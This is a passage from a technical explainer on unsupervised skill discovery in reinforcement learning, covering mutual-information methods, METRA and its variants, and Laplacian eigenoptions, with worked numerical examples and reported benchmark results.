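$$p(z) \propto e^{\ell(z)}, \qquad \ell(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim z}\big[\log q(z|s)\big]$$

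Here $\ell(z)$ is the average log probability that the discriminator assigns to skill $z$ while that skill is running. Suppose there are four skills, and the discriminator assigns 0.9 to the first while it runs but only 0.3 to each of the others while they run. The new sampling probabilities are $0.9/1.8 = 0.5$ for the first and about 0.17 for each of the rest. The first skill now runs three times as often as any other and gets three times as much practice, so it becomes easier to identify. The discriminator is also trained on more data from the first skill and assigns it more probability in ambiguous states, which lowers $\ell(z)$ for the others. Both effects widen the gap at the next update.

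Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, after Robert Merton's 1968 paper on how scientific credit goes to those who already have it. They measured it with the effective number of skills, which is the exponential of the entropy of the skill probabilities and equals 50 when 50 skills are equally likely. When they let the probabilities adapt as VIC does, the effective number dropped about tenfold on half-cheetah and on two simpler control problems, balancing a pole and driving a weak car up a hill. Their VIC was a modified DIAYN, so the experiment isolates the effect of learning the probabilities but does not test Gregor and colleagues' own system.

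DIAYN's uniform draw avoids the collapse because a weak skill keeps getting episodes to improve in, but duplicate skills keep getting episodes too. A uniform draw over codes also doesn't guarantee different behaviours. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Task Adaptation from Skills* that what a code does depends on the policy's learned parameters, and they construct a case where training with a uniform draw leaves skills that an observer cannot tell apart.

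### Exploring first, or paying for coverage

Several methods keep mutual information and add exploration. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (EDL), by Campos and colleagues, splits skill discovery into three stages. First, an agent explores, aiming to visit states as evenly as possible. Then a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from it, sorts the visited states into skill codes. Finally, a policy learns to reach the states that belong to each code. Because the codes come from states already visited, a distant state can be assigned to a skill before the policy has learned to reach it. However, the skills can cover only the states found in the first stage.

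CIC (Laskin et al., 2022) instead rewards exploration during skill learning. It starts from the forward form, $I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S|Z)$, which produces more varied behaviour in practice, according to *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023).

Rewriting the formula cannot encourage exploration by itself, because the two forms are equal. If every skill spreads over twice as much floor, $H(S)$ and $H(S|Z)$ both rise by $\log 2$ and the difference stays the same. CIC encourages exploration because it estimates the two terms separately. For $H(S)$, it measures how far a piece of experience lies from its nearest neighbours in a batch, so unusual experience scores higher. For $H(S|Z)$, it trains a contrastive model to match experience with the skill that produced it. This model does not subtract an equal amount for distance, so in effect CIC adds an exploration bonus to mutual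 information, as Park, Rybkin and Levine describe it.

The bonus did not solve the problem in their experiments, where CIC also left large parts of the walking environments unexplored. Park, Choi and colleagues likewise found that EDL's exploration stage covered less ground than their own method with a simulated ant and humanoid.

Exploration bonuses struggle with legged robots because a new leg pose counts as a new state just as a new location does. Ant has eight joint angles. If each could take three values, the robot would have $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible poses in a single spot, before counting speeds. Park, Rybkin and Levine tested several methods that only explore and learn no skills. Even on ant, where the agent receives exact positions and angles, these methods mostly produced chaotic movement and did not cover the floor.

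Dave and Rueckert write in *Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* that methods based on mutual information often either produce static skills or widen their coverage but make the skills harder to tell apart.

### The polytope of achievable behaviour

All of these failures could come from imperfect training. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an agent would learn if it maximised mutual information perfectly. They assumed a finite number of states $|S|$ and actions $|A|$, tasks whose rewards depend only on the state, and an algorithm that can consider every possible policy as a skill.

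A policy can be represented by its state occupancy. In an environment with three states, an occupancy is three numbers that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle. The rules of the environment usually prevent policies from reaching every point in the triangle. The points they can reach form a convex shape with flat sides, called a polytope. It is convex because an agent can flip a coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies, which gives an occupancy between theirs. A single policy that mixes their actions in the right proportion in each state has the same occupancy.

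A task's return is, up to a constant factor, the sum over states of occupancy times reward:

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\, r(s)$$

This is a linear function of the occupancy $\rho$, so some corner of the polytope always maximizes it, though other points may tie. Every corner is also the best point for some reward. An agent with one policy for each corner would therefore have an optimal policy for every task of this kind. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine call the search for the smallest such set the vertex discovery problem.

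Mutual information is the average KL divergence between each skill's occupancy and the average occupancy of all the skills, so it is largest when the skills lie far from their average. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine prove that the skills that maximize it lie at corners of the set of achievable occupancies, because moving a skill from the interior to a corner improves the objective. Every learned skill is therefore optimal for some reward.

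This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because that reward might be one nobody would set, such as a reward for lying on a particular patch of floor. The analysis also omits DIAYN's bonus for random actions, which tends to pull skills away from the corners because every corner contains a deterministic policy.

### Why most corners have no skill

The same paper shows that the objective generally leaves most corners out. At the maximum, all the learned skills are equally far from their average, measured by KL divergence. If one skill were further away than the rest, the algorithm could improve its score by running that skill more often.

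This condition limits how many skills there can be. The average occupancy consists of $|S|$ numbers that sum to 1, so $|S|-1$ of them are free to vary, and the common distance brings the number of unknowns to $|S|$. Each skill adds one equation, which sets its distance from the average equal to the common distance. With $|S|$ skills there are as many equations as unknowns, so another corner could join only if it happened to lie at exactly the same distance. The theorem assumes that this does not happen, a condition called "not concyclic", as when no extra corner falls on a circle through the others.

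The number of corners can be as large as $|A|^{|S|}$, one for each way of assigning an action to every state. In a 5-by-5 grid with four moves, maximizing mutual information yields at most 25 distinct skills, while there are up to $4^{25} \approx 10^{15}$ corners. A real grid would have fewer corners, because many of those policies differ only in cells that the agent never reaches. Training 50 skills to the exact optimum in this grid would make at least half of them copies of others.

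There can also be fewer skills than states. Suppose an arm's hand can be over the left of the table, over the right, or raised, and that three commands each send it to one of these places with fixed odds, wherever it was before. Repeating one command gives one of these occupancies:

| Command | Left | Right | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

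These are the three corners of the arm's polytope. If the agent uses A and B equally, their average is $(0.45, 0.45, 0.10)$. Both have a KL divergence of 0.31 from this average, so the mutual information is 0.31. C has a divergence of only 0.15 from it, so adding C lowers the mutual information, to 0.24 if all three are equally likely. The agent therefore maximizes mutual information by learning A and B and never using C.

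Now suppose a task rewards the agent for the time the hand spends raised. C would get an average of 0.30 per step, while A and B would each get 0.10. A controller that switches between A and B would also get 0.10, because both raise the hand equally often. The learned skills can therefore achieve only a third of the possible reward, even though the agent optimised its objective perfectly. The objective left out C, the only command that raises the hand often, because C's occupancy is close to a blend of the other two.

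Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine conclude that choosing the best learned skill will be suboptimal for many tasks. They also tried including actions in the mutual information, which raises the maximum number of skills to $|S| \times |A|$. In their example, the skills learned this way still reached three of the six corners.

### The best starting point for an unknown task

Their main theorem is more favourable to mutual information. It concerns the average occupancy of the skills rather than the skills themselves. Suppose an agent starts with occupancy $\rho$, an adversary picks a reward $r$, and the agent moves to a new occupancy $\rho^*$. The cost of adapting is

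$$\text{Adapt}(\rho, r) = \min_{\rho^*}\Big[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r] + D_{KL}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big]$$

The first two terms are the regret, which is how much less the agent earns than the best policy $\rho^+$. The last term is a charge for moving away from the starting point. The theorem states that

$$\min_\rho \max_r \text{Adapt}(\rho, r) = \max_{p(z)} I(S;Z)$$

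and that the best starting point is the average occupancy of the skills that maximise mutual information.

In the proof, the adversary's best reward makes the cost equal to $D_{KL}(\rho^+\|\rho)$, the divergence of the target policy from the starting point. The adversary picks the furthest target, so the agent wants a starting point whose furthest policy is as near as possible. The paper compares this to choosing a site for a facility so that the most distant customer has the shortest trip. By a known result in information theory, maximising mutual information solves exactly this problem. In the arm example, no policy is further than 0.31 from the average of A and B, while A and B are each 0.43 from C.

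The result depends on an adaptation step that no practical agent can take. The analysis assumes that the agent can change its occupancy directly and exactly, without collecting experience to learn what the reward is or how a change in its policy alters the states it visits. Mathematically, this is one step of natural gradient descent, which measures step size by how much a probability distribution changes. The paper describes the model as somewhat unrealistic and equivalent to a very strong hypothetical learning algorithm. The analysis also gives every skill its own parameters, whereas in practice all the skills share one network, which may be unable to represent some occupancies.

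### Starting from a skill instead of the average

Yang and colleagues object that the theorem describes a starting point practitioners rarely use. Most methods, DIAYN among them, begin from one of the learned skills. They therefore measure the worst-case distance from a task's best policy to the nearest skill:

$$\text{WAC} = \max_r \min_{z} D_{KL}\big(p(S|z)\,\|\,p_r\big)$$

Here $p(S|z)$ is the occupancy of skill $z$ and $p_r$ is the occupancy of the best policy for reward $r$. The result is called the worst-case adaptation cost.

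They also drop the assumption that rules out coincidences, which reveals another gap. Suppose five corners all lie at the maximum distance from the average, and two of them are close together. Several different sets of three skills can then reach the same maximum mutual information, including one that contains both of the close corners. That set covers fewer behaviours because two of its skills are nearly identical.

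To choose between such sets, Yang and colleagues score each skill $z$ by $I(S;\mathbf{1}_z)$, the mutual information between the state and whether that skill is running. They call the lowest score in the set LSEPIN, for "least separability and informativeness". A near-duplicate skill scores low because its states are similar to another skill's.

They link this measure to adaptation through an average. For a task whose best policy is furthest from skill $z$, the other skills lie at an average distance of

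$$\frac{C_z - p(z)D_z}{1-p(z)}$$

where $D_z$ is the distance from $z$ to that best policy and $C_z$ is the average distance over all the skills, including $z$. The nearest skill can be no further away than this average. Among sets of skills that all maximise mutual information, the one in which $z$ is easier to identify also runs $z$ more often, and that lowers the expression. To get from individual skills to the worst case overall, Yang and colleagues assume that the state space is large and that the best policy for the task is far from the average occupancy.

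Those assumptions matter because choosing skills by LSEPIN can give the worse set when there are few states. Suppose a hand can be over any quarter of a table, and each of four skills spends 90% of its time spread evenly over one half (left, right, near or far). Suppose also that every achievable occupancy is a mixture of these four. The left and right skills alone reach the maximum mutual information, 0.37, and so do all four together. LSEPIN is 0.37 for the pair and 0.12 for the full set, so it favours the pair. Yet the best occupancy for a task that rewards staying near is 0.88 away from both skills in the pair, while the full set already contains it.

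LSEPIN also cannot add a skill like C in the arm example, since it only chooses among sets of skills that already maximise mutual information. Yang and colleagues' other proposals replace KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. This distance is 2 cm for one pair of noise-free skills at the start of this section and 20 m for the other. Yang and colleagues prove that PWSEP, one of the algorithms that use this distance, can in theory find every corner of the polytope.

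## Learning skills that move far apart

A DIAYN agent whose two skills end 2 cm apart can score as well as one whose skills end 20 m apart. Three later methods, LSD, CSD and METRA, change the objective so that an agent scores more the further its skills take it. They learn a function $\phi(s)$ that turns each state into a point with as many coordinates as the skill code $z$, and reward the agent for moving that point in the direction of the code:

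$$r = (\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z$$

If a robot holds a pose, the point $\phi(s)$ stays still and the reward is zero. Swinging a leg forward and back also earns almost nothing because, without discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to $(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z$, which depends only on the first and last states.

Without some limit on $\phi$, training could raise the reward by multiplying $\phi$ by a million while the robot barely moved. Each method therefore requires

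$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\| \leq d(x,y)$$

for some measure of distance $d$ between states. The three methods differ mainly in $d$, which determines the behaviours that count as far apart.

### Distance in the state's own numbers

Park, Choi and colleagues proposed LSD in the same paper that measured how little DIAYN's robots moved. LSD's $d$ is the straight-line distance between two state vectors, so the limit makes $\phi$ 1-Lipschitz, meaning its output can never change by more than its input does. LSD enforces this with spectral normalisation, which rescales each network layer so that the layer cannot stretch its input. The agent can then increase its reward only by changing its state more, which leads to walking and running on ant and half-cheetah.

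Straight-line distance treats every number in the state alike. If the state lists the positions of a robot's gripper and an object on a table, moving the empty gripper 30 cm counts as much as moving the object 30 cm, and is much easier to learn. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* reports this problem on Fetch, a simulated robot arm, where LSD's skills moved the arm but not the object. Park, Choi and colleagues had avoided the problem in their own Fetch experiments with LSD by restricting the objective to changes in the object's state.

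Units matter too, because recording a joint angle in degrees instead of radians makes it count about 57 times as much in the distance. With camera images, the distance compares pixels, so a shadow can change it more than the robot crossing a room does.

### Distance as difficulty

CSD, the method that *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* introduces, counts a change as large if the agent's current skills rarely produce it. As the skills train, CSD fits a model that predicts the next state from the current one, with a mean $\mu(s)$ and a covariance $\Sigma(s)$ that describes how much each number usually varies. The distance is

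$$d(s,s') = (s'-\mu(s))^\top\,\Sigma(s)^{-1}\,(s'-\mu(s))$$

which grows as the transition becomes less probable under the model.

Suppose the gripper's position typically varies by 5 cm per step and the object's by 0.1 cm, and the model predicts no movement on average. A 5 cm gripper movement has a distance of $(5/5)^2 = 1$, while a 1 cm object movement has a distance of $(1/0.1)^2 = 100$. Once the agent has learned to push the object, the object's position might vary by 1 cm per step, and the same 1 cm movement has a distance of 1. The agent then gets more reward by finding something else that is hard to move.

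This $d$ isn't a proper distance, since it can violate the triangle inequality. Park, Lee and colleagues prove that any non-negative $d$ still works, because it places the same limit on $\phi$ as some distance that obeys the triangle inequality and never exceeds $d$. The 100 above is therefore an upper limit on how far apart $\phi$ can place the two states. If a chain of easier transitions also links them, $\phi$ can separate them by no more than the sum of $d$ along the chain.

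The CSD paper compared CSD with LSD, DIAYN and DADS on three Fetch tasks, in which the arm can push, slide or lift an object. Every method received the full state, and only CSD learned to move the object in all three tasks. LSD still fell short when its inputs were normalised or its limit was enforced the way CSD does it, so CSD's advantage seems to come from its learned distance. With the full state, CSD also performed about as well as the best earlier method did when that method's discovery model received only the object's position.

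The clearest numbers come from a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle. Each method learned 16 skills. The researchers then ran 50 episodes with randomly drawn skills and counted a task as found if at least one episode completed it.

| Method | Tasks found, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| CSD | 10 |
| DIAYN | 4 |
| LSD | 2 |
| DADS | 0 |

One success in 50 episodes is a low bar, so the table doesn't show whether the skills can complete the tasks reliably. The order in which CSD learned the tasks is better evidence that the distance works as intended. After about 4,000 episodes, the distance was large for moving a sliding cabinet door. It dropped once the agent could do this, and the agent went on to lift the kettle and open the microwave.

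CSD may miss slow-moving skills because it favours large changes in state, as Park, Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It also rewards rare changes, and rarity is only a stand-in for difficulty or usefulness. Pouring a drink and spilling it are both rare at first, so CSD would reward either.

### The Wasserstein dependency measure

METRA measures distance in time steps, but its derivation starts from mutual information. Mutual information is the KL divergence between two distributions over pairs of a state and a skill. The first, $p(s,z)$, contains the pairs that the agent produces. The second, $p(s)p(z)$, is what remains after shuffling them so that states no longer go with particular skills. Park, Rybkin and Levine keep both distributions and replace the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance:

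$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = \mathcal{W}\big(p(s,z),\,p(s)p(z)\big)$$

This quantity is the Wasserstein dependency measure. Suppose two equally likely skills end 20 m apart. Shuffling matches each skill with the other's end point half the time, so half the probability has to move 20 m, which averages 10 m (counting only movement between states). If the skills end 2 cm apart, the average is 1 cm.

Finding a Wasserstein distance directly means searching over every way of moving the probability. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality turns this into a search over scoring functions $f$:

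$$I_{\mathcal{W}}(S;Z) = \sup_{\|f\|_L \leq 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[f]\Big)$$

The first average is over the pairs the agent produces, and the second is over the shuffled pairs. The condition $\|f\|_L \leq 1$ means that the score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If the probability has to move 10 m on average, the average score can change by at most 10, and by the theorem, the best $f$ reaches this limit. In the example, if the skills end at −10 m and +10 m and have the codes −1 and +1, and $f(s,z) = sz$, then real pairs score 10 on average and shuffled pairs score 0, a difference of 10.

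An agent could train on this formula directly, but it would have to compare the running skill with many others at every step. Park, Rybkin and Levine simplify the formula in three steps.

1. They write the score as a product, $f(s,z) = \phi(s)^\top\psi(z)$, and limit $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately. With enough coordinates such a product can approximate any continuous score, although the two limits are not quite equivalent to the original one.
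2. They score only the final state. $\phi(s_T)$ equals $\phi(s_0)$ plus every change along the way. The starting state is independent of the skill, so its contribution cancels out, leaving one term per time step.
3. They set $\psi(z) = z$ and choose codes that average to zero. The shuffled part of the formula is the average change in $\phi$ multiplied by the average code, so it disappears.

The result is the sum over an episode of the reward $(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t))^\top z$, which LSD and CSD already used. Park, Rybkin and Levine note that those two methods also maximise a Wasserstein dependency measure, each with its own distance.

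METRA's distance is the temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It doesn't depend on units, or on whether the agent receives joint angles or camera images. It is also easy to impose, because it is enough to require

$$\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\| \leq 1$$

for every pair of states one step apart. If one state is 50 steps from another, the shortest path between them consists of 50 moves of length at most 1 in $\phi$, so $\phi$ cannot place them more than 50 apart.

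### One step of METRA

Suppose the code is $z = (1,0)$ and one time step changes $\phi$ by $(0.8, 0.1)$. The reward is $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.8$. The same step would give a reward of 0.1 under the code $(0,1)$ and −0.8 under $(-1,0)$. The squared length of the change is $0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65$, within the limit of 1. The reward for a step is at most 1, reached when $\phi$ moves one unit in the direction of the code, so the total reward for a 200-step episode is at most 200.

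METRA trains $\phi$ to increase the same reward while keeping to the limit. To do this it uses a dual variable $\lambda$, a penalty weight that adjusts itself during training. $\phi$ maximises the average of

$$(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z + \lambda \cdot \min\big(\varepsilon,\; 1-\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|^2\big)$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\lambda$ starting at 30. Suppose $\phi$ stretched the step above to $(1.2, 0)$. The first part would rise to 1.2, but the second would be $30 \times (1 - 1.44) = -13.2$. For the original step, the room left under the limit is 0.35, which the minimum cuts to 0.001, so the second part adds only 0.03. Without that cap it would add 10.5, and $\phi$ could score well by shrinking every step towards nothing.

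After each update to $\phi$, METRA raises $\lambda$ if violations outweigh the small credits, and otherwise lowers it slightly. It then trains the policy on the reward with soft actor-critic, as DIAYN does.

### Walking from camera images

Park, Rybkin and Levine tested METRA on five simulated environments. Quadruped has four legs and humanoid has a human-like body.

| Environment | What the agent observes | Steps per episode | Skill codes |
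|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 29 numbers | 200 | 2 continuous |
| Half-cheetah | 18 numbers | 200 | 16 discrete |
| Quadruped | Images | 400 | 4 continuous |
| Humanoid | Images | 400 | 2 continuous |
| Kitchen | Images | 50 | 24 discrete |

They compared it with eleven earlier methods. Four learn skills (DIAYN, DADS, CIC and LSD), six mainly explore, and LEXA explores while training a separate policy to reach chosen goals. To measure coverage, they ran 48 randomly drawn skills and counted the one-unit squares of floor the robot visited, or the one-unit stretches of track for half-cheetah. In the kitchen, they counted how many of six tasks the skills completed.

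METRA had the best coverage among the skill-learning methods in most environments, and it was the only one of the twelve methods to learn varied ways of walking from images. LSD learned to walk from state vectors but not from images. The comparison favored the exploration methods because it counted every place they had visited at any time during training. They did reasonably well in the kitchen but failed to cover the floor with either the ant or the humanoid.

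METRA also reached goals without further training. To get to a goal $g$, the agent uses the code that points from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(g)$. METRA did better than LEXA, DIAYN and LSD on all five goal-reaching tasks.

Park, Rybkin and Levine say they used no prior knowledge or supervision. However, they coloured the floors under the quadruped and humanoid with a gradient so that the agent could work out its location from the camera image. The agent still had to discover that location mattered, but most of the walking skills it learned varied its location, which a uniform floor would have hidden.

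### Is it still mutual information?

Park, Rybkin and Levine present METRA as a replacement for mutual information. In *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning), Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that mutual information mostly explains why METRA works. They address separately how METRA trains $\phi$ and how it rewards the policy.

They first argue that enforcing the limit on $\phi$ for every pair of neighbouring states would take a separate dual variable for each pair, while METRA has only one. They conclude that METRA limits only the average squared change in $\phi$ to 1, so individual steps can exceed 1. After training METRA on ant for 20 million steps, they sampled 10,000 transitions and found an average squared change of 0.9884. The individual values were spread out, and some were above 1.

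The measurement shows that METRA's limit is soft, but Zheng and colleagues leave the cap $\varepsilon$ out of their theory because it is small. METRA applies the cap to each transition separately, so a short step can hardly compensate for a long one. Suppose nine steps in ten have a squared length of 0.5 and the tenth has 5.5. The average is 1, which satisfies their version of the limit. In METRA's algorithm, the nine short steps contribute 0.001 each and the long one contributes −4.5, so $\lambda$ would keep rising until the long step shrank. METRA's $\phi$ should therefore stay closer to temporal distance than their account suggests.

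Next, Zheng and colleagues compare METRA's training of $\phi$ with a contrastive lower bound on mutual information, which rewards $\phi$ for matching each transition with the skill that produced it and not with other skills:

$$I(S,S';Z) \geq \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\phi^\top z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[e^{\Delta\phi^\top z'}\big]\Big]$$

Here $\Delta\phi = \phi(s')-\phi(s)$ and $z'$ is a skill drawn at random. The first term is METRA's reward. For small changes, the second is approximately $\|\Delta\phi\|^2/(2d)$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the code, so it penalises long steps much as METRA's limit does. With two coordinates and a change of length 1, the exact penalty is 0.236 and the approximation is 0.25. However, the two objectives match only when $\lambda = 1/(2d)$, and METRA adjusts $\lambda$ as it trains.

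The policy's reward is another matter, because METRA gives the policy only the first term. Zheng and colleagues call the missing second term the anti-exploration term. With two-coordinate codes and changes pointing exactly along $z$, the rewards would be:

| Length of the change in $\phi$ | First term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.58 |

With both terms, going from 2 to 4 adds only 0.4. This is a known weakness of mutual information, which increases very little once skills are easy to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues interpret the reward without the second term as an approximate lower bound on an information bottleneck, which is the mutual information between transitions and skills minus the information about transitions that $\Delta\phi$ retains.

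Contrastive successor features (CSF) is a simpler method based on this analysis. It trains $\phi$ on the contrastive bound, with a weight of 5 on the second term, so it needs no dual variable. The policy's reward is still only the first term. CSF learns successor features, a vector that predicts the total future change in $\phi$, instead of estimating future reward as a single number. It takes the dot product of this vector and $z$ to get the value of an action.

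They ran three ablations on ant, each with ten random seeds. Replacing METRA's objective for $\phi$ with the contrastive one preserved its performance. Restoring the anti-exploration term to CSF's reward stopped it from discovering skills. Replacing the product $\Delta\phi^\top z$ with other scoring functions, including a general neural network, made performance collapse. Across six environments, CSF performed about as well as METRA, and each did better on some tasks.

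The first ablation is good evidence that METRA does not need its Wasserstein derivation. The other two are evidence against the claim that mutual information explains its success, because agents failed when they maximised the full bound or other valid bounds on the same quantity. METRA and CSF both reward moving $\phi$ a long way in the direction of the code. Both also penalise changes in $\phi$ at each time step, so places that take more steps to reach can be further away in $\phi$ under CSF too. The choice between the two explanations therefore has little effect on which skills an agent learns.

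### Choosing which skills to practise

METRA samples its codes uniformly from all directions, which suits an open floor. In a maze, some directions lead straight into a wall and others into long corridors. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* that uniform sampling wastes practice in such environments, and that METRA's skills become too alike because they follow a few main directions.

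Their method, regret-aware skill discovery (RSD), trains a second policy that proposes skills for the agent to practise. In principle, regret is the gap between what the agent earns and the most it could earn, but nobody knows that maximum. RSD instead uses the recent improvement in the agent's expected reward for a skill:

$$\text{Reg}_k(z) = V_k(s_0|z) - V_{k-1}(s_0|z)$$

where $V_k(s_0|z)$ is the expected reward from the starting state at training stage $k$. A skill that is still improving gets more practice. Lack of improvement can mean either that the agent has mastered a skill or that it can't make progress on it yet, and RSD reduces practice in both cases. To avoid forgetting, it keeps up to 15 past versions of the proposing policy and samples from all of them.

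RSD also changes what a code means. In METRA $z$ is a direction, while in RSD it is a destination inside a bounded space, and the reward is how much closer the agent gets:

$$r = \|z-\phi(s)\| - \|z-\phi(s')\|$$

A METRA skill keeps earning reward as long as it can move further along its direction, while an RSD skill stops earning reward once it arrives. An RSD skill can therefore consist of going to the second corner and staying there.

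Zhang and colleagues tested goal-reaching in two mazes of similar shape, one for a simple moving point and one for an ant. The table shows the share of goals that each method reached without further training. METRA appears twice because the agent can either keep its first code or recompute it at every step.

| Method | Point maze | Ant maze |
|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 0.130 | 0.043 |
| DADS | 0.073 | 0.043 |
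| LSD | 0.304 | 0.362 |
| METRA, code fixed | 0.333 | 0.450 |
| METRA, code recomputed | 0.782 | 0.435 |
| RSD | 0.811 | 0.507 |

In the ant maze, RSD beat the better version of METRA by 5.7 percentage points, a relative gain of about 13%, slightly below the 15% in the paper's abstract. It still missed about half the goals there. In the point maze, it led by 2.9 points, much less than the 45 points METRA gained by recomputing its code. On an open floor, RSD covered less ground than METRA and LSD. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to RSD having to learn more skills in the same time, because its codes include distances as well as directions.

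In the image-based kitchen, RSD completed an average of 5.08 of seven tasks with 24 skills, compared with METRA's 3.94. With 32 skills, the averages were 4.55 for RSD and 3.99 for METRA, but METRA's results varied so much across the three seeds that this difference could be due to chance.

### Rolling, standing up and turning dials

Counting steps avoids LSD's trouble with units, but it also rewards any slow change that the agent can control. Suppose a humanoid lying on the floor can stand up in 60 steps and fall back down in 20. $\phi$ has only one distance between lying and standing, and the shorter trip limits it, so standing up can earn a total reward of at most 20. Park, Rybkin and Levine acknowledge that METRA uses the smaller of the two temporal distances, and say that this could be too restrictive where actions are hard to reverse.

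If the humanoid instead rolls across the floor, each step takes it further from where it started, and rolling back would take just as long, so it can earn up to 1 per step, or 400 over an episode. Rolling can earn up to twenty times as much as standing up, although a designer would probably have put standing up first. The gap narrows if the agent learns to walk. If walking covers the same ground in a third of the steps, the places that rolling reaches are only a third as far away in steps, and rolling earns at most about 133. Standing up is then worthwhile as preparation for walking, but an agent that has found only rolling has little reason to learn to stand up.

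To earn reward, the agent needs a quantity that changes slowly and that it can push in different directions under different skill codes. A dial with 1,000 notches would work as well as an open floor. If the agent can turn the dial one notch per step in either direction, turning it 400 notches counts as much as walking 400 steps. A clock would not work, because it advances equally under every skill and the codes average to zero, so the reward does too.

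The number of coordinates in $\phi$ determines how many such quantities it can track. Park, Rybkin and Levine prove that a simplified METRA, with a linear $\phi$ and a squared objective, is equivalent to principal component analysis on temporal distances. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. Suppose a robot needs 300 steps to cross a kitchen lengthwise or widthwise, 30 to open a cabinet and 10 to flip a switch. With two coordinates, this version would use both for the robot's position on the floor, and opening the cabinet would earn no reward. A third coordinate could represent the cabinet and a fourth the switch.

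The experiments fit this pattern. With two coordinates, METRA learned to represent position on the floor for both the ant and the humanoid, even though the humanoid's only input was images. More coordinates or more discrete skills generally gave more varied behaviour, and with discrete codes METRA also learned backflips and static poses. In a cluttered room, though, nobody knows in advance how many coordinates will go to large, slow quantities before one goes to a useful quantity. Some later methods use human judgements to shape the distance instead.

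## Finding options in the structure of the environment

METRA learns its skills and its measure of distance between states at the same time. An older family of methods starts with a map of which states lead to which, and derives options from the map's layout.

### A corridor with four cells

Suppose an agent wanders along a corridor of four cells, one step at a time. Its experience defines a graph. The cells are the nodes, and an edge joins any two cells that the agent can step between. Let $W$ be a matrix with a 1 wherever two cells share an edge, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that counts each cell's edges. The graph Laplacian is

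$$L = D - W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Now give each cell a number $u_i$. Multiplying out shows that $L$ measures how much the numbers change between neighbours:

$$u^\top L u = (u_1-u_2)^2 + (u_2-u_3)^2 + (u_3-u_4)^2$$

The smoothest choice gives every cell the same number. Its total is zero, but it contains no information about the layout. The other eigenvectors of $L$ are the next smoothest choices, each at right angles to all the smoother ones and scaled to length 1. In the corridor, the second eigenvector is about $(0.65, 0.27, -0.27, -0.65)$, with a total of 0.59, and its numbers fall steadily from one end to the other. The third is $(0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$, with a total of 2, and it separates the ends from the middle.

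In larger environments, the smoothest eigenvectors reflect the large-scale layout. If two rooms share one doorway, the numbers can stay nearly constant inside each room and change at the door, where few edges add to the total. The graph contains only moves the agent can make, so two cells on either side of a long wall can get very different numbers. The Laplacian representation describes each state by its numbers in the first few eigenvectors.

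### Walking along an eigenvector

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned each eigenvector $e$ into an intrinsic reward for moving along it:

$$r(s,s') = e(s') - e(s)$$

Since the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, the method trains two options for each eigenvector, one to raise its value at the agent's current cell and one to lower it. In the corridor, an agent that starts in the left cell and is rewarded for lowering the second eigenvector's value earns 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38 as it walks right. Each step back loses the reward earned by the matching step forward. No move from the last cell earns a positive reward, so the option ends there, though it can start in any other cell. The agent learns to walk to the far end of the corridor without anyone specifying that goal.

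These behaviours are called eigenoptions. Options from later eigenvectors tend to travel shorter distances. In the corridor, for example, the third eigenvector produces one option that goes to the nearest end and another that goes to the middle.

Options that speed up planning can slow down exploration. In a four-room grid, the hallway options that Sutton and colleagues built by hand lead to doorways, while the first four eigenoptions lead elsewhere and the fifth stops at a doorway. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling compared the two kinds by diffusion time, the expected number of steps a random walk needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another. Adding doorway options to single moves increased the diffusion time, because an agent that picks among them at random keeps moving between rooms and rarely reaches a corner.

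Using only a few eigenoptions also made exploration worse, since one long option can undo dozens of single steps. With enough eigenoptions, the random walk spread out much faster, and performance on a goal-reaching task was best with 64.

They also tried the method on Atari games, using the console's 1,024 bits of memory as the state. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a road, one option scored 28 points, close to the best learning algorithms of the time, although it was trained without using the score. But the researchers had looked through all 1,024 options for each game, whereas an agent would have had to find the good one itself.

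### Joining the two furthest states

An agent that has found no reward yet is more or less walking at random. Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, therefore tried to shorten the cover time, which is the number of steps a random walk takes to visit every state. A known result bounds its expected value for a graph $G$ with $n$ states:

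$$\mathbb{E}[C(G)] \leq \frac{n^2 \ln n}{\lambda_2}\,(1+o(1))$$

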